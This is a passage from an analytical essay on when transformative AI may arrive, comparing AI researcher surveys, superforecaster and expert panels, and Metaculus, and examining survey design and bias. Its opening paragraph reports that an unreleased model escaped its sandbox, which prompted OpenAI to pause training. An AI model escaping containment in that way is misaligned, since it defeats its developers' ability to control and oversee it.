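Since the summer of 2026, some of the people building AI have wanted it to arrive later, which could add a deliberate delay to the obstacles described so far. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown, and the other leading companies endorsed the call within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

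Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no safety incident prompted the decision. The company is moving more than 100 people to safety work and now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next. Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and wants regulators to have the power to block training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue in the meantime, though Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

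These measures would change forecasts by very different amounts. Suppose a company trains a new model every four months and makes no progress while it waits. A 14-day wait per model would then extend five years of work to about five years and seven months, and a 90-day wait would extend it to almost nine years. The real delays would be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models. Companies that don't wait could also overtake those that do, which is why Amodei wants a law.

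Forecasts differ in whether they allow for any of this, so two forecasters can agree about the technology and still publish different dates. Lifland and colleagues leave it out of their August forecasts, and Erdil's calculation has no separate allowance for it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a 37% chance that regulation or a delay caused by AI derails progress.

If transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving in the ten years to 2036 without a slowdown, and the hazard is constant, a two-year delay would lower that chance to 34% and a five-year delay to 23%. If the hazard after 2036 is the one implied by Karnofsky's figures, a five-year delay would lower the probability for 2060 only from 67% to 62%. However, the chance of a slowdown depends on how fast AI is advancing. Amodei wants one because he thinks progress has been drastically fast since the summer, so a long pause is most likely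 if transformative AI would otherwise arrive soon.

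## Asking AI researchers

The forecasts described so far come from a few people who have studied the question closely. Katja Grace has instead asked AI researchers more broadly. She leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Since 2016, it has run four surveys of researchers who published in the field's leading conferences and journals.

In each survey, AI Impacts asked about HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and full automation of labour (machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people). Respondents judged what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. For HLMI, they also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so their answers don't account for the kind of war or depression that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried about.

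| Asked in | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The first two samples consisted of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more conferences and journals, which doesn't seem to have affected the answers much. Grace (2022) reported the second survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and later corrections to the data moved it to 2060.

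AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The details here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at one of the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in one year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

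Expectations for particular tasks changed much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks they moved later. Researchers expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, the contrast suggests the 13-year change came partly from a new general impression of AI, and not only from a reassessment of what it could do.

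### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points on a timeline. Half of them see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and give a probability for each. AI Impacts then combines the answers in three steps:

1. It fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This is a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, with two adjustable parameters. Two parameters can't usually match three points exactly, so the fit is approximate.
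2. It averages all the respondents' curves, year by year.
3. It finds the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may be impossible. Davidson, by comparison, gave a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

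Averaging can produce a date that is far from the typical respondent's. Suppose two respondents give forecasts with constant hazard rates, one with a 50% chance of HLMI within 10 years and the other with a 50% chance within 100. The midpoint of their dates is 55 years away, but the average of their curves reaches 50% after 26 years, when the first respondent's curve is at 84% and the second's is at 16%. People who expect HLMI soon therefore pull the combined date towards their own more strongly than people who expect it late.

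### The probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100

Published summaries of the surveys mostly give the year by which the chance reaches 50%. If that year is M years away and the hazard is constant, the probability of arrival within t years is 1 − 0.5^(t/M). A constant hazard means that each year has the same chance of arrival, provided it hasn't happened already.

The formula fits the early part of the 2023 curves well. It gives 11% for HLMI by 2027 and 10% for full automation by 2037, and respondents gave 10% for both. For HLMI in the 2016 survey, it gives 27% by 2036, 49% by 2060 and 73% by 2100, close to the 20%, 50% and 70% that Karnofsky read from the survey's own curve. The table uses his figures for HLMI in the 2016 survey and the formula for everything else.

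| Survey | HLMI by 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Full automation by 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 11% | 22% | 38% |
| 2022 | 23% | 50% | 76% | 7% | 17% | 32% |
| 2023 | 31% | 66% | 89% | 9% | 24% | 44% |
| 2024 | 37% | 75% | 95% | 11% | 29% | 51% |

The highest figures are probably too high. When respondents disagree, their average curve flattens after its midpoint, because most of the remaining doubt comes from those who expect HLMI late. In the example with two respondents, a constant hazard would give 75% after 52 years, but the average of their curves is 64%. The 95% for 2100 is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

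PASTA should be at least as likely as HLMI at each date. The 2023 survey also asked directly about some scientific work. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and an even chance that by 2045 it could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Both dates are only slightly before their date for HLMI.

### Tasks and occupations

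Respondents in 2016 put full automation 77 years after HLMI, although it should follow closely. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Karnofsky took the gap as a sign that respondents hadn't thought very hard about the question. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from the 2023 results. Taken literally, the answers imply that AI will do everything better than people, including AI research, two generations before it can do every job. He suspects that respondents assumed life would go on at its normal pace.

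Grace and her co-authors write that they don't know the cause, but they offer several possibilities. One is that respondents were told to assume no major disruption only in the HLMI question. This can't explain much of the difference by itself. In the 2023 results, the chance by 2060 is 66% for HLMI and 24% for full automation. Disruption could account for the whole difference only if respondents gave it a 64% chance of preventing full automation by 2060.

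Respondents may also have read the questions differently. Some may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Others may have given the date when firms would actually replace their workers, although the question told them not to. These misreadings would explain why respondents expected full automation later, but 69 years is a very long delay for machines that are both better and cheaper than workers.

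The most interesting explanation is that earlier questions influenced the answers. Before dating full automation, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

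If so, the full automation answer is in one respect the more considered one, and Karnofsky's complaint counts against the *early* dates. But concrete examples help only if people know which work is hard to automate. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Programming and mathematics have since been among the areas where AI has improved fastest.

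Both answers should count, but people usually quote only the one for HLMI. Grace herself wrote in 2022 that the headline date "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation. Karnofsky also left them out when he noted that the 2016 survey matched his own probabilities. With equal weight on the two questions, that survey gives about 16% by 2036, 36% by 2060 and 54% by 2100, which is too low to support his 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. The same average for the 2024 survey is 24%, 52% and 73%, slightly above his figures for 2060 and 2100. Equal weights are arbitrary, though, and different weights would change how closely either survey matches his figures.

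### Years and probabilities

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked which year matched a given probability of HLMI put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The constant-hazard formula converts the first group's date to a 41% chance by 2036 and 78% by 2060, and the second group's to 23% and 53%.

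Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Nobody knows which form produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. This compromise is sensible, but it makes the 31% for 2036 an average of two quite different answers to what should be the same question.

The changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the levels, because AI Impacts used both forms of the question each time. In 2023, even the later of the two answers was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined answer in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also credits expert surveys with showing how opinions respond to events when questions are repeated. Researchers' forecasts have moved sharply closer since 2022, although we don't know what dates they would give for HLMI if the question were worded neutrally.

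### Who replies

Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 survey didn't reply, and those who did may differ from the rest, because people excited or frightened by AI have more reason to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. According to the review of the field, such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

One critic of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) calculated that AI Impacts had paid participants about $138,000 in total, and suggested offering 4,000 randomly chosen people $100 each to take part, to get a higher response rate for less money. This would cost less only if fewer than about 35% of them took part, but a 35% response rate would still be more than double the one AI Impacts achieved in 2023.

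Paul Christiano replied by asking how large the bias was likely to be. As an illustration, suppose half of all researchers give HLMI a 60% chance by 2036 and the other half give it 10%, so the true average is 35%. If the first group is twice as likely to respond, it makes up two thirds of the sample, and the sample average is 43%. That error of about 8 points is substantial, but smaller than the 18-point gap between the two forms of the question.

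Researchers can look for this kind of bias in the data. A commenter on *2022 ai expert survey results* suggests finding out which traits make people more likely to respond, and whether those traits correlate with particular answers. Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler did some of this work for the 2019 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that AI Impacts has also checked for participation bias. Such checks can only use traits recorded for people who didn't reply, and these rarely include an interest in the future of AI.

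Where respondents studied has a clear effect on their forecasts. In 2023, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A sample with 20 percentage points more of these respondents would therefore give a date roughly two years earlier, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The 2024 sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey team's explanation is that these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Their staff seem to expect faster progress than most people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*,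 1,334 employees took part. On average, they expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%.

Those 1,334 include many people who aren't researchers, and employees of an AI company have reasons to believe in its product. But they also use unreleased models every day. If such employees made up a tenth of the survey sample and gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2036, the overall figure would rise only from 37% to 41%. Their absence from the survey matters more to someone who thinks a few hundred people at the leading companies know much more than everyone else in the field.

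### Whether building AI helps people forecast it

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes its respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Researchers know which methods work and which problems those methods have not solved. But a forecast for 2060 also depends on investment, chip factories, laws and wars, and a specialist in computer vision may know no more about these than anyone else.

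Researchers also get little practice at long forecasts. Respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so most had never been able to check a 20-year forecast of their own against what happened. Some of their answers also suggest haste. When AI Impacts asked how much slower progress would have been with half as much computation, funding or data, surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%. Grace and her co-authors suspect that these respondents misunderstood the question.

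Respondents may not know their colleagues' opinions well either. Individual forecasts for HLMI ranged very widely, yet 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about its date, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot. Anyone who reports a consensus in the field after talking to a few researchers could easily underestimate the disagreement in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median panelist expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Such errors suggest raising the probability for 2036, but they are a poor guide to the probability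 for 2100, which depends on obstacles that no benchmark measures.

Technical knowledge is more useful for judging whether an idea is absurd. If most researchers knew of a reason why machines could not match people for centuries, the surveys would probably have revealed it. Even the answers on full automation, which give late dates, imply around a 10% chance by 2036, near Karnofsky's minimum, and this was already true in 2016. The surveys are good evidence that the probability of transformative AI is not negligible, but they give little reason to choose 50% over 30% or 70% for 2060, because changing a question's wording alone can move the answer that far.

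### How old the latest answers are

Respondents to the fourth survey answered in December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published the results and a year before programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents. They therefore gave their 2042 date for HLMI before seeing much of the evidence that has changed other forecasters' estimates.

AI researchers would probably give an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence now. Their estimate moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys, and at that pace it would have reached about 2034 by late 2026. But two surveys are far too few to establish a trend, and the estimate barely changed between 2016 and 2022.

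A newer but much weaker poll points the same way. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. Together, about two thirds thought AGI would exist by 2031. However, the poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far easier to achieve than HLMI. Just over half thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

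In Morning Consult polls of American adults, the share expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery before the end of the decade rose from 39% in August 2026 to 44% in September, NDTV reports.

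## Asking superforecasters, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. They also usually have no special knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice put the same questions about AI to both groups, in a 2022 tournament and in a panel that began in 2025. Anyone who registers can forecast on Metaculus.

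### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. According to an account by Rose Hadshar and the institute, forecasters worked in teams and went through four stages. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It then reported the median answer in each group.

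Two questions concerned events close to AGI. For one, participants estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. For the other, they estimated when a single system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, questions from many academic fields, interview-level programming problems, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

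| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Four tests, median year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI specialists | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

Only about 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts, five of them AI specialists, answered the Bostrom question. Replacing two or three of the experts could easily have moved the expert median.

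Each team wrote up its members' arguments. Those who expected AI early pointed to recent language models and argued that larger models would be enough, without a new theory. Those who expected it late thought a breakthrough was still missing and noted that many confident predictions about AI had failed. One team thought its members disagreed mainly because some projected from the last few years and others took a longer view.

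These forecasts were not independent of the ones already described. One team cited Karnofsky's three probabilities, which it called "very thoughtful numbers", and also drew on Cotra, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey. If such a team's forecast is close to Karnofsky's, that adds little support for his figures.

In a follow-up survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output in some year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%. A second question, which didn't mention AI, was whether output would grow that fast in any year by 2100. The second event includes the first, so it can't be less likely. Yet the superforecasters' median was 3.8% for the first and 3% for the second, the experts' was 16% and 10%, and the AI specialists' was 15% and 5%. Some respondents must have contradicted themselves, perhaps because the words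 "transformative AI" made fast growth easier to imagine.

On either wording, superforecasters thought explosive growth very unlikely. In the tournament itself, they put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 75% but the chance of growth above 15% at less than 3%. Most of them evidently expected growth to stay well below the level in Cotra's definition of TAI even with AGI.

The institute also ran Cotra's model with some superforecasters' forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, keeping her estimates of how much computation TAI requires. This gave a 20% chance that developers could afford the training run by 2050, compared with 46% using her own forecasts. Effective compute has since grown faster than even Cotra expected, so this part of the superforecasters' case for late dates no longer holds.

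The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Samotsvety counted any system that could pass a very demanding Turing test as AGI, but this definition is very unlikely to explain all of the gap between 31% and the tournament's 1%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

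The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people about once a month. It began in June 2025 with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Panelists give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasoning, and the institute usually reports each group's median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, says that little earlier work had systematically mapped the full range of expert and public views.

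The panel dated AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

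Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

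It would be a mistake to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, because the date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The unconditional probability is

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

In the same way, the experts' other two dates give 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the hazard is constant between 2050 and 2065, their unconditional probability passes 50% in about 2057. The quoted median is therefore about seven years too early as a median for AGI itself.

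Even the 40% is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 20%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which again multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives a 19%, 72% and 20% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 20%. If the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, multiplying the medians would give exactly the right median. The real panel is probably closer to that case, since optimism about AI would raise both answers.

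AGI must also be commercially available to count, so a company could have such a system in its laboratory for years without meeting the condition. In the panel's next wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The capability itself should therefore arrive slightly earlier than the panel's dates.

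Another question in the eighth wave was closer to Karnofsky's rough definition of TAI. Participants forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to the level that includes agriculture and 11% to the level above, which includes the rise of humans. The total, 35%, is about twice the 18% that Karnofsky's figures imply for TAI by 2040. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%.

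The experts' 35% for such an enormous impact by 2040 is odd, because their answers on AGI imply only 20% by 2039. One reason is that the 35% is an average, which a minority with very high probabilities can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. Some experts may also think AI could transform the world before it masters every office job. But the institute has given the printing press as an example of the same level of impact as agriculture, and an expert who had that in mind would be forecasting something much smaller than TAI.

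In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the panel forecast economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth reaching 10%. Like the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues, the panel expects far less growth from very capable AI than Cotra's definition requires.

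### The dispute over the progress scenarios

The panel predicted what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress up to then. The average prediction was 23% for the "rapid" scenario and 28% for the "slow" one. When the institute published these first results in November 2025, it reported the figures as the average expert's probabilities of rapid and slow progress by 2030, which the question had not asked for.

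A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mistake, and the blogger titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The share of the panel expected to vote for a scenario is not the probability that the scenario will happen. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" would then be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%. The reported 23% could therefore come from experts who gave rapid progress only about a 10% chance.

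We can't recover the experts' real probabilities, because we don't know which question they thought they were answering. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and nothing at the end reminded respondents that they were predicting votes. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question.

The institute corrected its text, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that people will still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also said that its main findings had other support. titotal accepted both points but recommended asking directly for the probability of rapid progress alongside a scoreable question. That seems the right solution, because a question about votes alone doesn't capture the opinion most readers want.

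Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. No scenario described less progress, and the options may have led respondents to expect more. A co-author of the report replied that panelists who expected less could still pick "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario's level. If readers disagree that much about what a scenario describes, the same percentage can represent very different forecasts.

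The question about AGI is better because experts answer it with a probability. But it is still the probability that the panel will say AGI exists, and this matters more for near dates than for distant ones. Suppose the panel has a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it exists and a 20% chance of wrongly announcing it if it doesn't. An expert who thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI should then answer 76%, while one who thinks there is a 10% chance should answer 27%. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so panelists also have to imagine how some later panel would judge.

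The short summaries of LEAP's results have other problems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the institute called superforecasters "bullish" about AI beating a forecasting benchmark when the full report was much more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in whether AI can outperform them. The institute's summary of the eighth wave also uses the 90th-percentile standard for AGI in the main text but "top human performance" in a footnote.

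### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 superforecasters expected AI to pass the four tests 14 years later than experts did, but by 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030.

Most of the change seems to have come from the superforecasters. In the tournament they put the probability of AGI by 2050 at about 20%, and their answers in the panel imply a little over 40%. The experts' figure was 45.5% in the tournament and about 40% in the panel. The definitions and many of the participants differ, so the small fall among experts means little, but the doubling among superforecasters is harder to explain by those differences.

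LEAP gives better evidence of a change of mind, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first wave and the eighth. Over those nine months, the average rating rose by 0.2 levels among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters. But three quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one.

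Track records don't settle whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though nobody has tested either on a question that takes 30 years to resolve.

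Within LEAP, experts' forecasts seem to differ little by profession. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on every question from the first three waves where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%. This counts against the common belief that economists expect less AI progress than industry staff do.

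This result doesn't rule out moderate differences between the groups. Most groups had about 70 people who disagreed widely, so a gap of several years could easily go undetected. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about the people closest to the newest models. The forecasts were also made in 2025, before the panel forecast a date for AGI.

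### Metaculus

Metaculus asks each user for a probability distribution over dates and combines these into a "community prediction" that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The older of its two AGI questions, on weakly general AI, opened in January 2020 and is credited to a user named Anthony (2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). The other, on the first general AI, followed in August.

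The table gives the medians on different dates, and the years between which the middle half of the probability for general AI lies.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Middle half for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | 2026–2038 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 2027–2041 |
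| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 2028–2045 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |

Metaculus' median date for general AI shifted most early on. One team in the 2022 tournament noted that it had fallen by 15 years in a few months, to 2042, as impressive new models appeared. It kept falling until at least February 2025, when Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave April 2030. By August the median was more than two years later, and in March 2026 it was still in 2032.

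In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was just under two years away. The date was slightly closer in the August 2025 copy of the question, but by the end of October it was just under two years away again. The forecast date had moved ten months later in the ten months since December.

That doesn't necessarily mean users thought AI had stalled, because both questions require one system to pass a particular set of tests that developers have little reason to attempt. A tournament team similarly argued that nobody would build a system specifically to pass its own four tests, so they might not be passed until a much better system could do so incidentally. If researchers lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the question about weakly general AI could stay open even after such AI exists in every important respect.

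The users are also self-selected. A commenter on titotal's post describes Metaculus as optimistic about AI and popular in online communities where many people expect AGI soon. Teams in the tournament disagreed about the site's reliability. One praised its record, while another cited a claim that its forecasts for technology lean towards early dates.

New forecasters can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. Between February and August 2025, the number of forecasters on the general AI question rose from 1,499 to 1,741. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each forecaster counts equally and names a single date, and that all 242 newcomers chose late dates. The median would then have moved from April 2030 to some time in 2032, which is most or all of the actual shift. LEAP avoids this problem when it compares answers from the same people, and those panelists came to expect more from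 AI over the nine months to spring 2026.

### The probabilities at the three dates

Only some of the published figures are for 2036, 2060 or 2100. The table estimates the missing figures by assuming a constant hazard between the nearest published dates, and gives a limit where there is no earlier or later published figure.

| Group and event | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (2022), Bostrom affirms AGI | 7% | 37% | 75% |
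| Tournament experts (2022), Bostrom affirms AGI | 18% | 58% | 85% |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022), four tests | 7% | 50% | 89% |
| Tournament experts (2022), four tests | 27% | 73% | Over 95% |
| LEAP experts (2026), AGI | Under 20% | 54% | 80% |
| LEAP superforecasters (2026), AGI | – | Over 40% | 80% |
| Metaculus (October 2025), first general AI | 59% | Over 75% | Over 75% |

LEAP's experts give probabilities close to Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 and above his two thirds for 2100. The AGI they forecast has to master every office job, which PASTA does not, but unlike PASTA it doesn't have to run a laboratory. Their figures therefore support his only loosely, and only if TAI is defined by what AI can do. If it is defined by economic growth, both the tournament and the panel point to far lower probabilities.

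For 2036, Metaculus users give their event about three times the highest probability that LEAP's experts could be giving to AGI. Part of the reason is that passing Metaculus's four tests is much easier than mastering every office job, which LEAP's definition requires. The two groups also have different participants, and no published question shows how much each difference contributes. Someone who wants a probability of TAI by 2036 should give more weight to LEAP, because its definition is closer to the work that would have to change for AI to be transformative. However, LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic led other forecasters to expect automated AI research sooner.

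## Checking past forecasts and revising current ones

AI researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s, and sceptics often cite those promises as a reason to dismiss today's forecasts. Two founders of the field made predictions in the 1960s that proved badly wrong. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

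Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the history of such forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He placed the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, but thought that people commonly exaggerate the hype in even the best-known predictions of that period. After about 1973, few experts said they expected human-level AI in the medium term, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task, and the money they might make. The complaint that AI is always twenty years away therefore fits the field's first seventeen years much better than the four decades after.

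A careful prior already includes most of what we can learn from the early failures about how hard the problem is. Davidson counts every year since 1956 as a failed attempt, and this barely lowers an estimate that was modest to begin with. We can learn more from them about the forecasters. If the field's founders would have predicted success within twenty years whether or not it was near, their prediction gave no information about when it would come, and the same may be true of a confident company founder today. A forecaster's record on predictions that can now be checked is a better reason to trust them than their confidence.

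### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers have sometimes also been too optimistic about narrower tasks. In the 2016 survey, they gave AI an even chance of handling phone banking as well as a person by 2022. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades the survey's 32 milestones, marks that one as not achieved, though it warns that such grading is subjective.

More recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The table compares five forecasts with what happened. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real faults in published software. The revenue figures are one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

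| Forecast | Quantity | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Best score on hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Cotra, December 2024 | Revenue of leading AI companies, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |
| Erdil, 2023 | Revenue one AI company might have in ten years | $30 billion | $47 billion in under three years (Anthropic) |
| AI 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
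| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

The first error looks very large, because the same experts didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that they are substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that this set, from LiveCodeBench Pro, contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the test is too small to show how far off the experts were.

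Larger tests have given similar results. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). By late 2025, many of the LEAP panel's superforecasters had a different view, and a quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030.

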